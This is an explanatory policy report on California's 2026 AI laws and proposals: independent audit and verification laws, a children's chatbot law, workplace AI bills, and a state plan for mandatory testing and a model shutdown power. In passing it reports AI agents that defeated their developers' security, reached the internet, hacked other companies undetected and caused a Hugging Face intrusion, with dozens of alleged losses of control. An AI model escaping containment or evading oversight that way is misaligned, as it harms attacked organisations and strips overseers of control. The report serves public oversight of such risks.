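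So the state still has power over developers' conduct, even though lawmakers chose to put few rules on conduct in SB 53. But a developer cannot look up in advance what these older laws require of an AI test, and nuisance claims against product makers have had mixed results in California. An appeals court upheld former lead paint makers' liability for nuisance in 2017, but a trial judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

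The general laws also work slowly. Bonta's subpoena came ten weeks after OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, whereas a report under SB 53 would have been due within 15 days. But a subpoena lets the state demand records, a power SB 53 does not give Cal OES. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from Bonta's investigation, not SB 53's reporting system.

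## The 2026 laws on independent AI audits

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about outside checks on AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve organizations to assess the risks of AI systems and models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) runs both programs.

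Ramos reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that Bauer-Kahan said the public could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, despite the article's headline. SB 53 had lost its audit requirement a year earlier, and California still had no law requiring independent audits of AI when the legislature passed these bills in August.

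### How the state approves verification organizations

GovOps has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements, approval criteria and removal procedure for independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no date for approving the first organization.

An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let GovOps check its claims. GovOps must consider at least whether the applicant can:

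- assess the risks of an AI system or model in operation, and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
- employ or hire people with enough technical expertise;
- manage conflicts of interest;
- stay independent of the company it assesses.

SB 813 has no computing threshold and is not limited to catastrophic risk, so hiring tools as well as frontier models could get an assessment.

Each approved organization must report every year to GovOps and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its approval. The report covers the organization's standards and methods, any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to its application. It does not have to include the organization's findings about any AI model.

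Under its procedures for suspending or ending an approval, GovOps must consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. It must also consider any conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity or competence. SB 813 sets no fines.

### Who must register as an AI auditor

AB 1405 regulates audits, which differ from the verification covered by SB 813. In a letter supporting SB 813, quoted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic said that audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while verification organizations can test the models themselves. For example, an auditor might check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its SB 53 framework, and a verification organization might run its own tests of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

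From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a compliance audit of this kind without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) makes no exception for voluntary audits. An organization that only tests models probably does not have to register, but the drafting is muddled because SB 813 defines a verification organization as a type of auditor that conducts compliance audits, but also provides that it need not conduct them.

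Registered auditors must tell GovOps which California laws they audit under, what certifications they hold and what procedures they follow, and GovOps publishes this information. Auditors must give each client a signed report with the results, the evidence for them and any remedies for the problems found. They must also state in the report whether the client followed its own safety protocols, as far as the audit covered them, and what the auditor could not examine. AB 1405 does not require anyone to send the report to the state or publish it.

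The main rules on independence are these:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- An auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client company may not work on the audit for 12 months after leaving.
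- A person working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.

The enacted version lets auditors start a job with a client the day after their part in an audit ends. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. GovOps can remove other auditors from the registry after giving them notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. It can also refer violations to the Attorney General.

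| Date | What starts | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The laws take effect | Both |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for GovOps to publish the rules for verification organizations | SB 813 |
| 12 months after approval, at the earliest | A verification organization's first annual report | SB 813 |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for GovOps to open the registry | AB 1405 |
| 1 January 2029 | Ban on compliance audits by unregistered auditors | AB 1405 |

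Auditors could have trouble if GovOps opens the registry on the last permitted day, because they would need to register on the same day that unregistered work becomes illegal.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

The first version of SB 813 would have let developers use certification as a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified AI product, unless the lawsuit involved intentional misconduct. The Attorney General would have approved the private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations".

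The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software developer liable. The committee argued that companies take precautions partly because they can be sued, and that the bill would remove that incentive.

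The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. The bill required the Attorney General to approve at least one certifier.

Consumer lawyers and child advocates opposed the shield, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected to other parts of the bill. McNerney agreed in April 2025 to weaken the shield, and the January 2026 version of the bill dropped it.

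| Version | Who approves the assessors | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes the developer took reasonable care until contrary evidence appears |
| January 2026 | New state commission | No special effect |
| July 2026 | New state commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
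| Enacted, September 2026 | GovOps | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the January change. The committee's criticism and consumer groups' opposition are the most likely explanation. By July, those groups were no longer registered opponents. Industry remained opposed, and TechNet now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives" for companies to take part.

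The January version also proposed a state AI commission, and by summer the bill called for the commission to write two tiers of voluntary safety standards. Legislative staff expected this to cost tens of millions of dollars. The Department of Technology, which advises the legislature on SB 53's definitions, warned that it and the commission might give conflicting recommendations about frontier models. On 24 August lawmakers removed the commission and its standards from the bill.

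The Senate had passed SB 813 in January by 31 votes to 7. The Assembly passed the much smaller bill on 30 August by 67 to 6, and the Senate approved the changes the same day by 37 to 0. Anthropic, Encode and Fathom supported the final version. The only listed opponent was the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

AB 1405 passed the Assembly in June 2025 with 62 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but stalled that August when a Senate committee held it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that GovOps had estimated the bill's cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. In 2026 the two lawmakers presented their bills as a pair, and the philanthropic Omidyar Network (2026) supported both.

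### One assessment, from application to lawsuit

Suppose an evaluation company applies to GovOps in February 2028. It submits its staff's qualifications and a set of hacking tests, and GovOps approves the company in June. A large frontier developer then pays it a fixed fee to assess whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks on its own.

The evaluators find that the model can break into a simulated hospital network, and they recommend two safeguards. The developer adopts one and releases the model in October. SB 813 does not require either company to publish the findings or send them to the state. The summaries that SB 53 requires in the developer's transparency report still disclose some information.

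The evaluation company files its first annual report in the summer of 2029. The report describes the company's hacking tests in general terms and does not have to mention this model.

In 2030 the model, acting as an agent, shuts down a real hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses. The developer points to the assessment as evidence of care. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury can give the assessment weight and still find the developer negligent. The hospital's best reply may be that the developer ignored one of the assessment's two recommendations.

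Under the bill's first version, a certificate would have defeated the hospital's claim. The enacted clause may change little, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed sound safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025.

The developer might also struggle to use the clause. The Business Software Alliance (2026) pointed out that SB 813 does not say who formally identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it fits the case. The hospital could also argue that a test of a model is not an "audit", since the law defines a covered audit as a check of internal controls. If that argument succeeded, the developer could still offer the assessment as ordinary evidence.

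A developer that skips an assessment risks a plaintiff telling the jury that it never sought an outside opinion. SB 813 does not prevent this, though it says that failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. The Business Software Alliance warned that companies might buy audits defensively, which would make the system less voluntary. It asked lawmakers to bar plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit alone to establish negligence, but they did not.

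### Auditors that companies choose and pay

Under both laws, the company chooses its assessor and pays it. In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards in a "race to the bottom". It was criticizing the first version, under which a lenient certificate could have saved a developer from large damages. A lenient assessment would help a developer less now, but it could still reassure customers and impress a jury.

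Fathom instead expected a "race to the top" in which companies with good safety practices would use verification to win business from competitors. That could happen if customers can tell a demanding assessor from an easy one. SB 813 helps them somewhat by requiring GovOps to publish its approval criteria. But no one has to publish the assessments, so a developer can advertise a favorable one and not mention the rest.

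The laws let a verification organization charge market rates but forbid fees that depend on its conclusions, and an organization that distorts its findings could lose its approval. A developer can still pay in full for a harsh assessment and hire a different assessor the next year, because the laws don't limit switching. They also don't limit how much of an assessor's income may come from one client. There are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could ruin a small evaluation company.

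Experience in another industry suggests the worry is justified. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in a randomized experiment. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. A smokestack reading is also far easier to check than a judgment about an AI model, which probably leaves more room for leniency in AI audits.

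Anthropic supported SB 813 but has proposed a similar remedy. In a June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), it suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. It also wanted evaluators to publish their reviews. California adopted neither idea. GovOps can add independence standards for registered auditors under AB 1405, but it cannot stop verification organizations from taking money from the companies they assess, because SB 813 expressly allows them to.

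Independent assessors would not help much if they were incompetent. The Business Software Alliance objected that SB 813 requires no minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods. GovOps could require all three, so the assessors' competence will depend largely on the criteria it writes by 2028.

### What the laws add to SB 53

Neither law gives developers new duties, either to disclose information or to follow prescribed practices. AB 1405 prescribes how auditors must act, much like the licensing rules for accountants, and requires them to disclose their qualifications and procedures. SB 813 imposes duties only on organizations that apply for approval.

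SB 813 creates a way to recognize independent evaluators but does not ensure that anyone uses them. It therefore only partly puts into law independent evaluation, a main recommendation of the governor's expert working group. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presented the bill as enacting that recommendation.

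It may still make a later mandate easier to pass. Four industry groups that opposed AB 1405 called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that the field lacked standards for audits and for auditors' conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that this gap had done more than any lack of interest to keep California from requiring audits. A 2025 committee analysis of AB 1405 did name three auditing firms and credited their growth largely to a New York City law that requires audits of hiring software, but testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes different skills.

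The Business Software Alliance thought California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. GovOps will indeed have to set criteria without knowing what future audits must cover. But if the state had required audits before there were enough qualified auditors, developers would have had nobody competent to hire. Newsom's November 2026 plan addressed the slow deadlines and the question of mandatory audits.

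From 2029, anyone a large developer hires to audit whether it follows its SB 53 framework will have to be on the state's registry.

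## The 2026 bills on children, workers and consumers

SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires audits of companion chatbots that children use. Newsom signed it the day after the two audit laws, neither of which requires a company to undergo an audit. It was one of 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI that he signed at his first ceremony of the season, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026).

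Newsom had until 30 September to act on the 1,160 bills of all kinds that lawmakers had sent him. That month he signed dozens that dealt with AI and its effects, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported. Many of them are prescriptive, unlike SB 53.

### SB 243, a veto and SB 1119

California first regulated companion chatbots in October 2025, when Newsom signed SB 243, also by Padilla. The law defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1119* (2026) that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also fit this definition.

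SB 243 is largely about disclosure. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human and keep a protocol against content that encourages suicide. Starting in July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. For users they know to be minors, they must prevent sexually explicit material and provide a reminder every three hours to take a break.

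That same month Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* reproduces, he wrote that the restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He promised to work with lawmakers on another bill in 2026.

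SB 1119 was the result. Its short title, Adam's Law, apparently refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help.

From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children under 18 use its chatbot has these main duties, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

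- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess how it could harm children and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.
- Turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these default settings.
- Refer children at risk of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. If the threat is credible and imminent, also alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or help the child connect directly to a crisis line.
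- Take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human or conscious, or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support.
- Publish a child safety policy that describes these protections.

Operators also may not sell children's personal information or use what a child says in a chat to build targeted advertising.

SB 1119's "reasonable measures" standard addresses Newsom's objection to AB 1064, which would have required companies to keep children away from any chatbot foreseeably capable of the listed behavior. SB 1119 lets a company offer such a chatbot to children if it takes reasonable measures, and one harmful answer doesn't by itself prove a violation.

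The Attorney General and local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could bring a penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue for damages over violations of the main safety duties. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

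Operators must have an independent auditor check their compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Operators must post a high-level summary of each audit online, which neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires.

AB 1405 bans audits by unregistered auditors only from 1 January 2029, the day the first child safety audits are due. An operator could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an unregistered auditor in 2028.

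### Industry objections and the final changes

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition argued that companies could hardly apply a standard based on severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in development and resilience. It also called yearly risk assessments and audits burdensome.

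TechNet wanted lawmakers to see how SB 243 worked before adding to it. It considered fixed time limits unsuitable for general-purpose assistants, which a 17-year-old might use for schoolwork. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost for small companies. It also argued that a ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment.

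Lawmakers accepted several of these points between late June and the final vote:

- Audits became due every two years instead of every year, and smaller operators got their exemption.
- Risk assessments became tied to new or substantially modified chatbots instead of a yearly schedule.
- A ban on excessive praise or flattery replaced the one on sycophancy.
- Punitive damages disappeared, along with researchers' access to audit data and a yearly public report on the audits by the Attorney General.
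- SB 1119 repealed SB 243's separate rules for minors, which dealt with part of TechNet's complaint about overlap.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The June version would have blocked notifications only at certain hours, while the final one turns them all off by default. Lawmakers also added the rule against simulated romance after children's advocates and a teachers' union asked for limits on artificial intimacy. The Senate approved the final text on 31 August by 39 votes to 0.

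A related bill, SB 300, would have prohibited companion chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for children. It passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026), but by April the Assembly had not sent it to a committee. SB 1119 overlaps with much of SB 300.

### The child safety exemption and federal pressure

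SB 1119 fits the December 2025 order's exemption for child safety laws well, since its purpose is to protect users under 18. It fits less well if an operator chooses not to determine its users' ages. The operator must then give everyone the children's protections, which would also limit what adults can do with the chatbot.

SB 243 fits the exemption less well than it did when Newsom signed it, because its specific duties toward minors are gone. Its main remaining rules, which require a suicide protocol and a notice that the chatbot is not human, protect users of all ages. If Congress preempted state chatbot laws except those on child safety, SB 1119 could survive while much of SB 243 did not.

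The Justice Department could still sue over SB 1119. It might challenge the requirement to keep a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child's illness unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device. A correct diagnosis is a truthful output, and the order is directed against state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The rule against chatbots claiming to be human is easier to defend on this point because that claim is false.

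There is little sign that SB 1119 was narrowed because of federal pressure. The objections in the Assembly and Senate committee records are about cost, vague wording and overlap with SB 243. The Assembly committee's 26-page analysis does not mention the December 2025 order, though lobbyists may have raised it in private.

Legislative staff paid more attention to the First Amendment. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected courts to accept the required notices because they state facts and protect children. It also thought the limits on advertising were narrow enough for courts to accept.

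Courts have not settled the harder question of whether a state may restrict what a chatbot says. The Assembly committee's staff argued that it may when the AI is "operating on its own" and not passing on a person's message. They pointed to a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which the judge rejected a First Amendment defense by Character.AI, a company that lets users create chatbot personalities. The case settled before a higher court could rule.

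### The ballot measures

Californians can also pass a law by direct vote if its supporters collect enough signatures, and the governor cannot veto it. Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, tried this after Newsom vetoed the bill.

Its first proposal, the California Kids AI Safety Act, reached the Attorney General's Office on 22 October 2025. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, described it as an expanded AB 1064 and expected it to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. The proposal would have kept chatbots with dangerous capabilities away from children, required independent safety audits, banned the sale of children's data and prohibited internet-enabled devices in schools.

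In early 2026 Common Sense Media worked with OpenAI on a different measure, which covered age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy and audits. The *Parents Kids Safe AI Act Amendment 1* (2026) also protected companies' use of encryption, so a provider would not have had to weaken its security to read or disclose encrypted messages.

Other child safety and technology groups objected to the measure and to OpenAI's part in writing it. In March they published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the campaign.

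The measure still influenced the law. SB 1119 built on its framework, according to the Assembly committee, but legislators could amend the bill after hearing from critics. Voters would have had to accept or reject the initiative as written. The legislature also generally needs voters' consent to change a law passed by initiative, unless that law allows amendments, so OpenAI's preferred terms could have been hard to revise later.

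A separate proposed initiative would have created a California AI Safety Commission. Lawmakers dropped their own plan for an AI commission from SB 813.

### Workplace surveillance and automated firing

Labor unions pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills in 2026 and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven. He vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

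AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state or collect neural data, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). Neural data means measurements of activity in the nervous system. The ban covers public and private employers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*.

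The May version of the bill, summarized in the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), was much broader. It would also have banned tools that drew conclusions from how employees walked or inferred whether they were engaging in legally protected activity, such as organizing a union, and it would have restricted facial recognition. The final law contains none of these limits.

The scope of the remaining ban on emotion recognition is uncertain. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. AB 1883 bans such a tool if it estimates what an employee feels, but an employer could argue that it only rates how the employee treats callers and so measures performance.

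The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the penalty is up to $500 per violation. If an employer used emotion-recognition software on 1,000 employees, the maximum could be $500 or $500,000, depending on whether a court counted one violation or one per employee.

Business groups objected to AB 1883's restrictions and to the risk of lawsuits. The California Farm Bureau, in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), wrote that the bill would severely restrain tools for safety and management and let employees sue. The enacted text expressly permits surveillance for safety if it avoids the two banned uses. The text is less clear about whether employees can sue, because it names only the commissioner and prosecutors as enforcers but also allows an employee to recover a penalty.

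AB 1883 also lets an employer working on aircraft, defense, space or national security products use an otherwise banned tool if that is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law or contract. This exception makes it harder to argue that the state law conflicts with federal obligations.

SB 947, by Senator Jerry McNerney, limits automated decisions about discipline and firing. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, by the law firm Wiley, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision from 1 July 2027. If the employer relies mainly on one, a person must corroborate the result and the employer must give notice. A warehouse could still use software to flag a slow worker, but a manager would need to check the case before firing the worker.

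The Farm Bureau complained that SB 947 regulates low-risk uses of software and creates compliance costs and legal risk. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated employment decisions, SB 7, in 2025. He objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and "unfocused notification requirements", according to Cease and colleagues. SB 947 focuses more narrowly on discipline and termination.

The labor bills that Newsom signed on 30 September also include SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, and AB 1331, which bans employers from using surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

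Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the new laws but told Johnson that the state still needed to regulate AI in health care. Newsom did sign protections for the judgment of doctors and other licensed providers who use AI tools with patients. Another new requirement is that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias.

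Newsom had also signed an executive order on 21 May to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI. A governor's order directs state agencies, so the new duties for private employers required legislation.

### Consumers, biology and data centers

Several of the consumer bills aim to help people tell what is real. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires popular generative AI services to offer a free detection tool and mark the content they generate. Newsom delayed the law in 2025 and asked the legislature to fix its technical problems. On 30 September 2026, he signed an update and a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the governor's office. Other new laws address deepfakes used for fraud or impersonation and require that public comments at local government meetings come from real people.

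AB 1864, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, addresses biological weapons, one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53, by regulating companies that make synthetic genes. It requires them to follow safety guidelines, verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. These checks cover materials that someone would need to make a weapon, whichever AI model advised them.

Newsom also signed laws to protect people who live near data centers. The federal order's exemptions cover data center infrastructure, so these laws may face less federal pressure than rules on AI models.

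### Whether lawmakers turned to disclosure

Some of the 2026 bills are procedural. They require a step, such as a human check, before a company acts, rather than mainly requiring disclosure or dictating a result. The table sorts the main measures by their most important duty, though several impose more than one type of duty. It omits AB 2564, on prices set from personal data, because the bill's outcome is unconfirmed.

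| Type | Measure | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 951 | Disclose when AI causes mass job losses | Signed 30 September |
| Disclosure | AI Transparency Act update | Help people identify AI-generated material | Signed 30 September |
| Prescriptive | SB 1119 | Limit how chatbots interact with children | Signed 10 September |
| Prescriptive | AB 1883 | Don't use AI to infer employees' emotions or collect neural data | Signed 30 September |
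| Prescriptive | AB 1331 | Keep surveillance tools out of workplace bathrooms | Signed 30 September |
| Prescriptive | SB 300 | Keep chatbots from producing sexual material for children | Passed the Senate; held in the Assembly in April |
| Prescriptive | OpenAI and Common Sense Media initiative | Protect children who use AI | Sponsors halted it |
| Procedural | SB 947 | Have a person check automated discipline and firing decisions | Signed 30 September |
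| Procedural | AB 1864 | Verify gene synthesis customers and check orders | Signed 30 September |

The mix of bills did not shift toward disclosure after Trump's order. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 and SB 7 two months before the order, and in 2026 he signed narrower bills on the same subjects that still regulate conduct. The changes follow the objections in his veto messages more closely than anything in the order.

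Newsom also had political reasons to sign. Unions had linked the labor bills to his presidential prospects, and the children's bill passed the Senate without a dissenting vote. The order may have discouraged some lawmakers from introducing other bills, but that effect would not appear in a list of introduced bills.

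## California's November 2026 plan for mandatory AI safety rules

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two audit laws, Governor Newsom told his administration to study how California could make outside checks on AI developers mandatory. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) replied two months later with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency recommends that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing against them, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. SB 53 contains none of these measures, and most need new legislation.

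### Executive Order N-9-26

In *Executive Order N-9-26*, Governor Newsom justified acting by citing recent apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes "undetected for months". He added that some company leaders had called for a slower pace and stricter rules, and he blamed the President and congressional leaders for federal inaction.

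The order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In his veto message, Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and by September 2026 he could point to real incidents.

The order asked GovOps whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

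1. requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already produce;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outside checks that it still works;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events, such as those that large developers had recently reported.

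Newsom also brought forward the deadlines in the audit laws. GovOps must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete the groundwork for the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. He could do this by executive order because the statutes set only the latest dates for these steps. He could not move the ban on compliance audits by unregistered auditors, which still begins on 1 January 2029, so auditors should have about a year to register before then.

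### What GovOps recommended

Four outside experts advised GovOps on the report:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI;
- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, who ran the White House science office under President Biden;
- Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

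They had eight weeks between Newsom's announcement of the panel and publication. The working group behind SB 53 had almost nine months.

The table compares current law with the main proposals, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and by Lost Coast Outpost.

| Subject | Law now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
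| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Outside verification | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Evaluators | GovOps approves them; companies choose and pay them | The state licenses them and considers assigning them to companies |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, and report more kinds of event |
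| Shutdown | No specific duty or state power | Developers demonstrate they can do it; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Automated AI research | No duty to disclose how much computing power it uses | Developers disclose the amount |
| AI that designs its successor | No specific limit | The state can cap its development and use |
| Whistleblowers | SB 53 protects employees | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

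### State standards and compulsory verification

Under the plan, the state would write minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones. Developers would no longer decide the substance of safety rules in their own frameworks. Lawmakers had rejected a milder version in August, when they cut a state commission and its voluntary standards from SB 813.

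If the state required developers to keep any model taking a hacking test off the internet, an independent evaluator would inspect the test environment and check whether the isolation worked. Under SB 53, a developer must isolate the model only if it has committed to doing so in its own framework, and no outsider has to check.

Verification during training and development would also cover models that a company doesn't release. A check only at release would not have covered the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

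Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, said the report called for evaluators embedded in the companies. His comment appears in *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's page of endorsements. Embedded evaluators could examine unreleased models and test records directly instead of relying on what a company sent them. But more people would then have access to closely guarded systems, so the state would need strict rules on what evaluators could copy or take away.

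Companies might still press evaluators to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them.

The state could revoke the license of an evaluator that lacked independence or expertise. GovOps also suggested that lawmakers consider letting state officials assign evaluations. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors gives that idea some support.

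But Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays evaluators. He found this restraint encouraging, though it also postpones the decisions that will most affect evaluators' independence. If companies keep choosing and paying their evaluators, a mandate would guarantee audits but leave companies with an incentive to choose lenient auditors.

GovOps would also add a surcharge to the fees companies pay evaluators and use it to fund the planned CalCompute cluster. The surcharge might count as a tax under California's constitution, since it would raise money for something other than overseeing the companies. If so, it would need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

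### Faster reports of more incidents

A 48-hour deadline would be stricter than the 72 hours New York and Illinois will require. It would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role the day after connecting the attack to its agents. A wider definition that covered loss of control without injury could have made a larger difference. It might have required a report in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack.

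Such a rule could also produce many reports. If each of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit had required a report within 48 hours, OpenAI might have had to write many reports before anyone understood what had happened. Arnold and Llerena's mix of rapid and periodic reports could limit this burden. Bullock thought the incident recommendations were close to what he would have proposed, but warned that much would depend on the wording of the legislation.

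Whistleblower protection for contractors would restore a provision that lawmakers cut from SB 53 in 2025, and it would matter more if outside testing were mandatory.

### The power to shut down a model

Under the shutdown proposal, developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models in an emergency, and independent verifiers would check their plans for containing a dangerous model. The state could also order an immediate shutdown. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

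A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but it may be unable to stop copies that customers run elsewhere or a model whose weights anyone can download. SB 1047 limited its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. A new law could do the same, but the state would then have no quick way to stop a dangerous model that had already spread.

For a shutdown power to work, someone also has to notice the danger in time. In the Hugging Face case, it would have helped only if the law had also required OpenAI to report its early warnings, or if an evaluator in the laboratory had been able to alert the state. The shutdown proposal therefore depends on the proposals for incident reports and verification.

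An emergency order also raises a question of due process, the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before taking away property or liberty. A mistaken order could cost a developer a lot of money and cut off hospitals or businesses that depended on the model. But the Constitution does not always require a hearing first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately halt mining that posed an imminent danger. Mine operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

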